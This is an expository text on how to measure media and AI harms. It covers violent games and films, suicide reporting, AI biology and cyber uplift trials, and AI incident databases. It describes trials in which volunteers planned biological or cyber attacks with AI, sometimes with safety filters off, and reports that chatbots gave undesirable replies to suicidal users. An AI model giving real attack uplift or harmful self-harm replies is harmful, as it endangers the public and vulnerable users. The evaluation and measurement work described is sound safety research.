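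Przybylski and Weinstein used a registered report, in which a journal accepts the plan for a study before the results are known. They surveyed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15, who said which games they had played most in the past month and for how long. A coder who did not know the purpose of the study looked up each game's official violence rating. The teenagers' parents or carers rated their behaviour, such as fighting and bullying, so no one reported both the gaming and the aggression. Earlier surveys had led them to expect a correlation of about 0.21 between violent gaming and aggression, but Przybylski and Weinstein found 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.10.

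This figure is probably a little too low, because Przybylski and Weinstein adjusted for how aggressive the teenagers said they were. If games had made them more aggressive, the adjustment would have removed part of that effect. Without any adjustment the correlation was 0.08, still far below 0.21. Teenagers who agreed that they spent a lot of time playing video games did have higher aggression ratings, with a correlation of 0.25. Przybylski and Weinstein had asked about this only as a check, and they point out that without a registered plan they might have made this correlation their main finding.

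### Violent films and assaults

In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (2009), the economists Dahl and DellaVigna used film releases as a natural experiment to study real assaults. On some American weekends in 1995–2004, up to 12 million people saw strongly violent films, and on others almost nobody did, depending mainly on what the studios had just released. Dahl and DellaVigna compared the size of these audiences with 2.3 million assaults that police recorded by date and hour. Assaults fell when audiences were large, whereas they should have risen if violent films made people violent.

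| Change in assaults per million viewers | 6 p.m. to midnight | Midnight to 6 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly violent films | −1.3% | −1.9% |
| Mildly violent films | −1.1% | −2.1% |
| Non-violent films | −0.6% (not significant) | −0.6% (not significant) |

Bad weather might fill cinemas and empty the streets, so Dahl and DellaVigna adjusted for weather, season, holidays and television audiences. They also replaced each weekend's actual audience with a prediction based on the following weekend's audience, which rain on the first weekend would affect less. As a placebo test, they matched assaults with audiences from the wrong dates and found no systematic effect. Assaults did not rebound on the following Monday and Tuesday or over the next three weeks, so people had not just postponed them. Dahl and DellaVigna estimate that violent films prevented about 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

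### How both results can be true

Laboratory experiments and studies of film releases estimate different effects. Let *v* be the number of assaults a group commits after a violent film, *n* the number after a non-violent film, and *s* the number if they had spent the evening some other way. Experiments estimate *v* − *n*, and studies of film releases estimate *v* − *s*.

A hypothetical group of men who like both violent films and fighting would commit 30 assaults after an evening in bars, 12 after a non-violent film and 16 after a violent one. An experiment would look for the 4 extra assaults caused by the violence on the screen. But releasing the violent film would prevent 14 assaults overall, because it would keep the men out of the bars.

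The audience also differs from a laboratory sample because people choose their films. Dahl and DellaVigna calculated that if potential offenders were no more likely than anyone else to watch violent films, an audience of a million would include one in 300 potential offenders. Keeping those people in a cinema for half the evening would cut evening assaults by about 0.17%. The actual fall was 1.3%, so potential offenders must have been more than seven times as common in the audience as in the population. Spending diaries make this ratio more plausible, because they showed that young single men alone were over-represented by a factor of about three.

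Alcohol probably explains much of the fall in assaults after midnight, when the films were over. American cinemas rarely served alcohol, and the fall was larger for assaults that involved alcohol or drugs. It was also two to three times larger for offenders aged 21 to 24 than for those aged 17 to 20, who were below the legal drinking age.

The crime data also contain a hint of the laboratory effect. Strongly violent films attracted more young men than mildly violent ones, and Dahl and DellaVigna calculated that this difference alone should have reduced night-time assaults by 3.1% per million viewers, but assaults fell by only 1.9%. Extra aggression aroused by violent scenes may explain the gap, but so could chance (p = 0.08), and the calculation assumes that potential offenders choose films much as young men in general do.

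The two estimates are useful for different decisions. The laboratory figure applies to people who see violence unexpectedly, for example in a trailer during a family programme. The crime figure applies to proposals to restrict violent films, because a restriction could increase assaults in the short run. Neither measures the effect of years of viewing. The national average can also hide opposite local effects. According to *Advertising, Movies and Crime*, violent crime rises with violent films in some American markets, falls in others, and does not change significantly in the rest.

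### Reports of celebrity suicides

Experiments are even less useful for studying suicide, so researchers mostly compare death rates before and after a widely reported event. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies that tracked suicides for up to two months after news of a real death. Suicides rose by an average of 13% in the 28 days after reports of a celebrity's suicide, according to the University of Bristol's *Suicide and the media* (2020). When reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%, according to an NHS summary, SPS's *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*.

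A risk ratio of 1.13 is small enough that a modest hidden factor could explain it in a comparison of different people, such as smokers and non-smokers. These studies instead compare a population with itself a few weeks earlier. Genes, upbringing and long-standing illness hardly change in that time, so a hidden factor would have to be something that changed in the same weeks, such as the season or other news. Such a factor would be unlikely to increase deaths by the method in the headlines more than deaths by other methods. The case for a causal effect is therefore fairly good. However, the death and the coverage happen at about the same time, so some of the rise may be a response to the loss itself and not to the way journalists reported it. With only two months of follow-up, researchers also cannot tell whether some of the deaths would have occurred later anyway.

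### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

On 31 March 2017 Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about the suicide of a teenage girl. Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues analysed monthly American deaths from 2013 to 2017 in *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (2020). They used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend and seasonal pattern forward to estimate the rate expected without the show. Among people aged 10 to 17, the suicide rate in April 2017 was 1.29 times the expected rate (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.53). They found no significant change in older age groups.

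Homicide served as a negative control because social conditions influence it as they do suicide, but a series about suicide should not affect it. The homicide ratio for the same age group was 1.01, which counts against a general rise in violent death but does not rule out other causes specific to suicide, such as pressure at school.

Bridge and colleagues had expected the series to affect girls most, but only boys showed a significant increase, with a ratio of 1.35. Both sides in the later dispute probably gave this too much weight. The ratio for girls was 1.15, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.50, and a gap that size between boys and girls could easily arise by chance.

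Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, raised a more serious problem. Suicide among young men had been rising for years, and among those aged 15 to 19 it jumped by 20% between 2016 and 2017. After removing a curved trend from the data for boys, Romer still found a rise in April, but he also found an equally large one in March, before the series was released. Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that both of their models had included the trend and the seasons, that Romer's had ignored the seasons, and that Netflix had shown trailers throughout March. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, answered that the Bridge team's forecast allowed only for a straight-line trend. Online searches about suicide did not noticeably increase until April, which makes the trailers an unlikely cause of the March rise.

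Bridge and colleagues' estimate of 195 extra deaths between April and December depends heavily on their forecast. About 1,346 people in the age group died by suicide in those months, so the forecast must have been about 1,151. A forecast 10% higher would reduce the excess to about 80, and one 17% higher would eliminate it. The published interval of 168 to 222 deaths is much too narrow to reflect this uncertainty. It matches the interval for a simple count of 195, which doesn't allow for error in the forecast.

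Weekly death counts later supported Romer's conclusion about boys. Adolescent suicides follow the school year and tend to rise from March to April, and adjusting for this pattern and the longer trend left no effect of the series among boys. The evidence of harm to girls is better, though it concerns injuries rather than deaths. *'13 Reasons Why' Probably Increased Emergency Room Visits for Self-Harm* (Felton, 2023) estimated 1,297 additional visits by teenage girls in the month of release, a rise of 14%. Self-harm is far more common than suicide, so a study can detect a smaller change, and girls were the group researchers had expected the series to affect.

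The series may also have helped some viewers. Romer describes a survey about the second season in which vulnerable people who watched all of it were less suicidal afterwards than those who watched none, while those who stopped partway did worse. The people who stopped may have already felt worse, so this is weak evidence that finishing the season helped. If a story harms some people and helps others, the national suicide rate shows only the net effect. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of 27 articles on the series, found reports of both harms and benefits and concluded that the research was too limited in its methods to support a firm causal claim.

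### Applying this to AI

Studies of AI also rely on stand-ins for harm. A researcher might measure users' mood after a week with a chatbot, count how often the chatbot agrees with a delusion, or, in research on misuse, give people a harmless substitute task. A stand-in measures harm well only if changing the exposure changes the stand-in and the harm together. Without evidence of that, researchers should limit their conclusions to the stand-in. The American Psychological Association did so in 2015, when it linked violent games to aggression but not to violent crime, as *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* recounts.

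Displacement matters at least as much for chatbots as for films. An hour with a chatbot may replace an hour with friends, an hour of sleep, or an hour on a forum that gives worse advice. Developers choosing between a flattering and a neutral version of a chatbot need to know the effect of its manner, which they can measure by randomly assigning users to one version or the other. For a proposed ban, it is more relevant to ask people to give up chatbots for a month, because such a trial measures the whole effect, including whatever they do instead. The flattering version could be worse than the neutral one and still be better than what some users would otherwise do. Research on pornography and sexual offending includes a similar argument about substitution.

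AI studies also leave analysts with many choices. Four ways to measure chatbot use, five measures of mental health and three age groups allow 60 possible analyses, and at the usual 5% threshold about three will be significant by chance even if chatbots have no effect. Registering the analysis plan in advance prevents researchers from picking out those three. Researchers can also run every reasonable analysis and report the full range of results. Selective publication could distort research on AI in either direction, because journals tend to favour striking results and companies have reason to publish reassuring ones.

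Finally, a small average effect can hide a large effect in a few people. In the invented chatbot example, the rise from 24 to 30 admissions per 100,000 could mean that risk rose slightly for everyone, or that it doubled from 600 to 1,200 per 100,000 for the most vulnerable 1% of users and did not change for anyone else. Average questionnaire scores are even less likely to reveal such a group. If depression scores rose by one standard deviation in 1% of users, the average would rise by a hundredth of a standard deviation, and a trial would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Studying the vulnerable group directly is far more efficient, but researchers have to define the group before they see the results, because choosing it afterward makes it easier to find an effect by chance.

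## Randomised trials on harmless substitute tasks

Uplift trials, in which volunteers attempt a substitute task with or without AI, usually let the control group use the internet. The AI developer Anthropic chose this comparison for its trials because the internet is "the most easily accessible alternative".

Developers used to rely mainly on written tests. As long as models knew less biology than experts, developers could argue that the models would not help an attacker much. That argument no longer works. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, most public question sets on dangerous biology quickly became too easy for AI. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection tested 13 downloadable models on questions about laboratory work with human pathogens. All scored between 48% and 61%, compared with a reference score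 of 31% for human experts.

A model can do well on a test and still be of little practical help. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the example of a model that can spot errors planted in a published laboratory procedure but may not be able to help someone work out why their own experiment failed. Only a trial with people can settle whether a model helps in practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven leading developers to have run such a trial by July 2025. The groups in that trial had 8 to 10 people, who spent up to two days drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon.

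### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Seventy-seven could use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk and came from unrelated sources, so nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous.

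Staff told the participants what to achieve but not how. Active Site registered the trial's main outcome in advance, and the scientists who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them. A firewall blocked the internet group's access to AI, although four members later admitted to using it occasionally. The trial measured what the models could contribute with the developers' safety filters off.

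The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group managed all three, compared with five in the internet group (P = 0.759). The rates for each task come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | AI and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
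| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell growing came closest (P = 0.059). That difference became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who had attended at least 35 sessions, with 80% succeeding in the AI group and 63% in the internet group. This comparison is less trustworthy because it drops people after randomisation, and those who stayed in the AI group may differ from those who stayed in the internet group.

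Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who never starts a task fails every step in it, so a small lead at the beginning can carry through to the end. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after they knew the main result. It makes a modest benefit more likely than no benefit, but is weak evidence.

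### What the trial could have detected

The trial was too small to tell whether AI had doubled the completion rate. A trial's power is the probability that it will find a statistically significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. To detect a rise from a rate *p₁* to a rate *p₂*, each group needs approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

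people. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a rise from 6% to 12%, the expression in square brackets is 0.0564 + 0.1056 = 0.162, and the squared difference is 0.0036. The result is 7.84 × 45, or about 350 people in each group. Active Site had about 76.

The problem was the low success rate, which left very few successes to compare. Detecting a doubling from 30% to 60% would take only about 40 people per group. Active Site had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At those rates, 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. Outside experts and experienced forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, they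 had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial does make a very large effect unlikely. The risk ratio for completing the core tasks was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% completion rate by the upper limit of 2.62 gives about 17%, so the data fit badly with the 27% that the experts had predicted for the AI group, and even worse with the 40% in Active Site's plan.

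### Novices at a computer

Trials on computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The paper's headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high, at just over 17% compared with about 5%.

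On questions about practical virology, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without it scored 5%, and experts scored 22%. The experts could not use AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On general molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. Some participants evidently overruled the models' correct answers or did not get the best answers from them.

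Novices with AI did no better than those without it on one long virology task, scoring 0.53 against 0.58. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, which they suspect removed most of AI's advantage, because AI can help people find the right paper. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is uncertain. Still, it suggests that uplift depends on what the control group already has.

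The 57 participants provided less information than 57 people would in an ordinary randomised trial. Ten people without a scientific background answered most kinds of question over two months, alternating between AI and the internet in a fixed order. The other 47, who could program, typically did one longer task each. Hundreds of answers from the same ten people are better evidence about those ten than about novices in general. Still, the gap between AI and the internet is so large on several sets of questions that chance is unlikely to explain it.

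Results on computer-based tasks therefore differ from results in the laboratory. One explanation is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing something and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching it. Novices may also ask poor questions. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, although people who uploaded more images were no more successful at growing cells. Finally, the models may have given bad advice.

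### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Evidence for the third explanation comes from *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND. It re-examines the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method before doing any work by hand. Making these choices is a purely computational problem, so AI should have been able to help.

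Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original study coded 56 of those 60 as having chosen correctly. On those figures, only 12 of the 56 people who chose correctly (21%) went on to succeed, which suggested that poor manual skill was the main obstacle.

The coding was too generous. Many participants had requested several materials, of which the correct ones were only some, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded everyone by what they had used in their last attempt:

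- 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination.
- 4 had used a right combination with the wrong method.
- 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked.

The apparent success rate at the hands-on step is then 12/29, or 41%. The overall completion rate is still 12/77, or 16%, because the error was in an intermediate measurement. But the error changes the explanation for the failures, and therefore the forecast for better models. If poor manual skill were the main obstacle, better advice would help little. If all 60 had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with the 18% of the internet group who succeeded.

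This calculation is optimistic because the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. Coding by the last attempt also raises the figure, because someone who tried the right combination, botched it, and then switched to a wrong one counts as having chosen wrongly. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore describe 41% as an upper limit on the success rate. The true rate is probably between 21% and 41%, and both bad advice and lack of skill held people back.

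Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models avoid several serious mistakes that the 2025 models made and cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift. It is hard to predict how much more from the models' answers alone, because novices would still have to follow the advice correctly.

### Smaller trials and trials with experts

Most other trials have been small. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory*, describe a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten novices attempted a routine exercise with bacteria. Those with AI did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A pilot of this size can show whether the tasks and scoring work. Even with ten people in each group, the difference in average scores would have to be about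 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large, for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A task can also be too easy. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports a small laboratory study that found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet. AI cannot help much when people already succeed without it. Active Site had the opposite problem on its core tasks, where almost everyone failed.

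Anthropic's 2026 safety report on its Claude Mythos Preview model describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists planned how to carry out a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Even experts can evidently benefit from AI. However, none of the plans was fully workable, and the trial tested only planning, not laboratory work.

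In November 2026 Reflection published a trial of Beam, its first downloadable model. Twenty people without scientific training spent five hours planning how to recreate a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another downloadable model. An expert scored the plans. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group averaged 6.6, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56 points. Without this person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

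Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial cannot support this conclusion because it had no group without AI. It could at best compare Beam with Kimi, and it was too small to do that reliably. The person who scored 56 also deserves more attention than an outlier usually gets. A single capable attacker could do a great deal of damage, so if one novice in ten can get much further than the rest, that person may matter more than the average. Twenty people are too few to estimate how common such users are, or to tell whether the model caused this one's score.

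A larger trial in a different field had results much like Active Site's. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test 157 people on simulated cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had mostly insignificant effects on whether people completed whole attacks, and almost nobody finished the harder ones. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. It helped novices most with the first steps, perhaps by giving them enough knowledge and confidence to continue. Here too, AI seems to have helped people begin a long task more than it helped them finish, and a lack of manual skill can't explain this because the task was done on a computer.

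### When uplift is large enough to matter

Trials use such different tasks, participants and scores that it is hard to say which results should worry anyone. A tiny improvement can be statistically significant in a large trial, and a dangerous one can be insignificant in a small trial. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, propose deciding in advance how much uplift counts as dangerous, and then testing whether a model exceeds it. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

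One trial tested an unreleased model with 527 participants who had limited scientific training. One group wrote attack plans with only the internet and revised them with AI the next day. A second group wrote plans with only the internet, and a third wrote them with AI from the start. The three groups let researchers measure separately how much AI helps people create a plan and how much it helps them improve one. Experts who did not know which plans involved AI scored them on criteria including accuracy, completeness and likely success.

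Uplift counted as material if AI improved both new and revised plans on at least one measure. Each improvement had to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons and equal to at least 10% of the scale. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Experts rated some of the model's instruction as equal to a specialist's in all four fields, so expert-level answers did not reliably mean material uplift. The developers then retrained the model and strengthened its content filters, and it no longer exceeded the threshold when they repeated the test.

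Fixing the rule beforehand has the same advantage as registering an analysis plan, and it also makes a developer say what result would change its plans. But 10% of the scale is a poor threshold for rare events. One panel of experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Even if the panel had given the plans made without AI no chance, the rise would have been only 2.6 percentage points. AI could have doubled or tripled the estimated chance without crossing the threshold, although other measures, such as accuracy, might have revealed the change. A threshold stated as a ratio would catch such cases, but it would also be crossed when a negligible risk doubled and stayed negligible.

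Under this rule, a model also passes if the trial finds no statistically significant effect, which rewards small trials. It would be safer to require the whole confidence interval to lie below the threshold. Luca Righetti, who helped to run the Active Site trial, later wrote for the research organisation METR that a future trial might find a larger uplift, such as a rise of 15 percentage points. The upper end of Active Site's interval corresponds to a rise of about 11 points, so the 2025 models would pass if the threshold were 15 points. If it were 5 points, the trial would be inconclusive, and a developer could not use it as evidence of safety.

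### From a trial to an attack

A well-run trial measures the effect of AI on the people and tasks in the trial. Volunteers differ from attackers most obviously in their motives. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus at the end, and participants could not study the tasks outside the sessions. Someone determined to cause harm might practise for months and learn to use AI much better. On the other hand, the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and did not have to hide their work. Hong and colleagues also separated the tasks and simplified some of them, so completing all three core tasks falls far short of making a dangerous virus.

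The comparison with the internet was also artificial, because participants could read online forums but could not post questions or email anyone for help. A real attacker might find a knowledgeable person to ask, in which case AI would add less. Safeguards also differ between trials and ordinary use. Active Site had the filters switched off, but in the RAND trial refusals slowed half of the people with AI. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Righetti thinks nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect, which seems right because these differences push the estimate in opposite directions.

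Models also change faster than researchers can run trials. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out during its eight weeks. It cost $1.9 million, similar to some written tests, so Righetti thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money. He proposes a large trial about every six months, with cheaper tests of each new model in between. If a trial finds a problem, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts but not on one that people have already downloaded, so trials of downloadable models need to happen before release.

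The largest gap is in evidence on experts' laboratory work. Published trials with trained biologists have tested written plans and answers, and the large laboratory trial recruited only novices. Experts might benefit more from AI than novices did, because they already have the manual skills and could probably recognise bad advice that misled the novices. But they may also need less help. Neither the novices' results nor the experts' written scores can show which effect is larger. A laboratory trial with experts would be more difficult to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success is harder to define when they attempt something new.

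Finally, a plan's score is an expert's opinion about what would happen if someone carried it out. The rise from 0.37 to 0.64 in Anthropic's trial does not mean an attack became 27 percentage points more likely to succeed, or 1.7 times as likely. A plan with most steps right can still fail because of one mistake, and correcting that mistake might barely change the score. A risk model would also need other inputs, even if the score measured success perfectly.

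## Incident reports and company records

Records of real events contain evidence of how many people attempt attacks and how many are injured, which uplift trials cannot show. News articles, hospital notes, donated chat logs and company investigations describe people who may have been harmed by AI or may have used it to harm others. But these cases are not a random sample, and the records usually leave out people who used AI without incident.

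### What a count of incidents measures

Two of the best-known collections are the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers send news articles for editors to check, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which uses a language model to sort news stories. In 2026 the first held 1,460 incidents and the second 9,218, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They point out that a raw count mixes three things:

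Recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × probability that a harm enters the records

Suppose the invented chatbot from the first section has a million users, that 30 in every 100,000 enter hospital with a psychotic episode in a year, and that one admission in ten reaches a database. The database gains 30 incidents. The next year the number of users doubles, the rate falls to 20 per 100,000, and journalists, now alert to the subject, report one admission in five. The database gains 80 incidents. The yearly count has nearly tripled, although each user's risk has fallen by a third.

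Even a complete count of cases would not measure the harm AI causes. In the first year of this example, 24 of every 30 admissions would have happened without the chatbot. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm" that implicates an AI system. That is sensible for an archive, but inclusion does not establish whether the harm would have occurred without the system.

Some harms are far more likely than others to enter an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it and record it. The record must then reach someone who reports it, and the database must pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. A harm with an 80% chance of passing each stage has a 26% chance of passing all six, while one with a 50% chance at each stage has less than a 2% chance. Databases are therefore much more likely to include dramatic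 injuries to English-speaking users of well-known products than, for example, harm from a credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes in ways that are hard to notice.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, acknowledges the same bias towards large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet, which may reflect OpenAI's fame and number of users as much as the safety of its products. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, takes its largest block of records from a single research site. It also records each event once, whether it had one victim or thousands.

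Some distortions are fairly easy to correct. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adjusts for the delay between an event and its report. If 60% of incidents usually reach a database within three months, then 30 records after three months suggest an eventual total of about 50. The paper's model also uses Google search volumes to separate changes in risk from changes in public attention. This adjustment is riskier, because searches may rise because harm has risen, and it would then hide a real increase.

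### Estimating harm and use separately

Mengesha and colleagues begin with a monitoring question, which names who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count, and over what period. One of their questions asks how many incidents involving injury or property damage autonomous vehicles have per million miles on American public roads in a calendar year. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

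- **Tier 1:** an authoritative source that measures the quantity directly.
- **Tier 2:** a combination of partial sources, with incident databases supplying a minimum for the harm.
- **Tier 3:** a plausible range from experts.
- **Tier 4:** abstention, if that range spans more than a hundredfold or the experts cannot agree.

An analyst who isn't allowed to abstain could easily mistake missing data for safety. If the estimates of harm and exposure are both good enough, the analyst divides harm by exposure and checks the direction of each trend.

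| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

The vehicle question has unusually good data because American regulators require companies to report crashes. Reported incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. The rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles, so the trajectory is "mitigating". Mengesha and colleagues abstained on three other questions, about cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams. Attackers do not report their failed attempts, so the total number of attacks is unknown.

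A constant reporting rate cancels out in a comparison of two periods. If a database catches one incident in 20 every year, recorded incidents will still double when harm doubles. But the rate will probably change after a widely publicised death or lawsuit.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case study concerns American users who turn to a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It estimates the number of these conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The model estimated that the 2024 entries represented 2 harms and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025.

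Of the 12 entries, six described individual people, three reported safety tests in which chatbots had given bad replies, and three were what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, which describe a general pattern. Two of the composite narratives account for nearly the whole total. One was a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was an assessment of chatbot characters designed to promote various harms. The apparent surge in harm therefore comes mostly from the publication of these two documents, and OpenAI's counted distressed users, not bad replies. The search software is designed to give no result when either period has fewer than three matches, so the database alone is not enough to establish a trend.

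The OECD monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite narratives, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Duplicates arise partly because the monitor processes news in four-day windows and may count a later article about the same event as a new event. The monitor can also record research as an incident. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) is based on a Danish study of psychiatric records and includes an automated explanation that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening mental health and suicides. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the researchers emphasise that they documented no direct causal relationship.

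Because the databases were too sparse, Mengesha and colleagues built their main estimates from other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues inferred from OpenAI's published tests that 60% of ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these figures to all chatbots and combined them with estimates of the number of American users.

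| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with undesirable replies | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with undesirable replies | 60% | 33% |

They concluded with medium confidence that total harm had grown while each conversation had become safer, a trajectory classed as "mitigating". After rough allowances for error, their program assigned weights of 58.6% to "mitigating", 9.8% to "escalating" and 31.6% to "unclassifiable".

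The improvement depends on OpenAI's assessment of its own models, which may not apply to its competitors. The direction of the trend is fairly robust to this. If a third of the conversations took place on other products that did not improve, the share of undesirable replies in 2025 would be about 42%, still well below 60%. A more serious limitation is that the study counts replies, and a bad reply may do no damage. These figures cannot show how many people hurt themselves or how many would have done so without a chatbot.

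### How uneven reporting creates an effect

Comparisons between users and non-users are more fragile than comparisons between years. Take 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users of a harmless chatbot, with 10 mental health crises in each group. Families and doctors report half of the crises among users, because the chatbot seems remarkable, but only a tenth of those among non-users. The records then contain 5 crises among users and 1 among non-users, which looks like a fivefold risk. In general:

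Apparent risk ratio = true risk ratio × (reporting rate among users ÷ reporting rate among non-users)

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each report as 1 divided by its probability of entering the records. A report about a user has a probability of 0.5, so it counts as 2 crises. A report about a non-user has a probability of 0.1, so it counts as 10. The corrected totals are 5 × 2 = 10 crises among users and 1 × 10 = 10 among non-users, so the false effect disappears.

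Mengesha and colleagues do a simple version of this calculation for fraud. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government agency or a consumer body, so each complaint represents about 20 victims. At that rate, the roughly 42,000 complaints in 2024 about one kind of cryptocurrency scam would mean about 850,000 victims. The surveys were done before deepfakes were common, so the true number of victims per complaint could be quite different.

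The reporting rates have to come from outside the incident data, for instance from a survey that asks a random sample of people about crises, whether or not anyone reported them. If deaths are more likely to be reported than milder crises, each needs its own weight. Weighting cannot correct for a type of case that never enters the records. Large weights also make the estimate unstable. In the example, the estimate for non-users depends on a single report. With 10 crises and a 10% chance of reporting each one, there would be no reports about 35% of the time, and the estimate would be zero.

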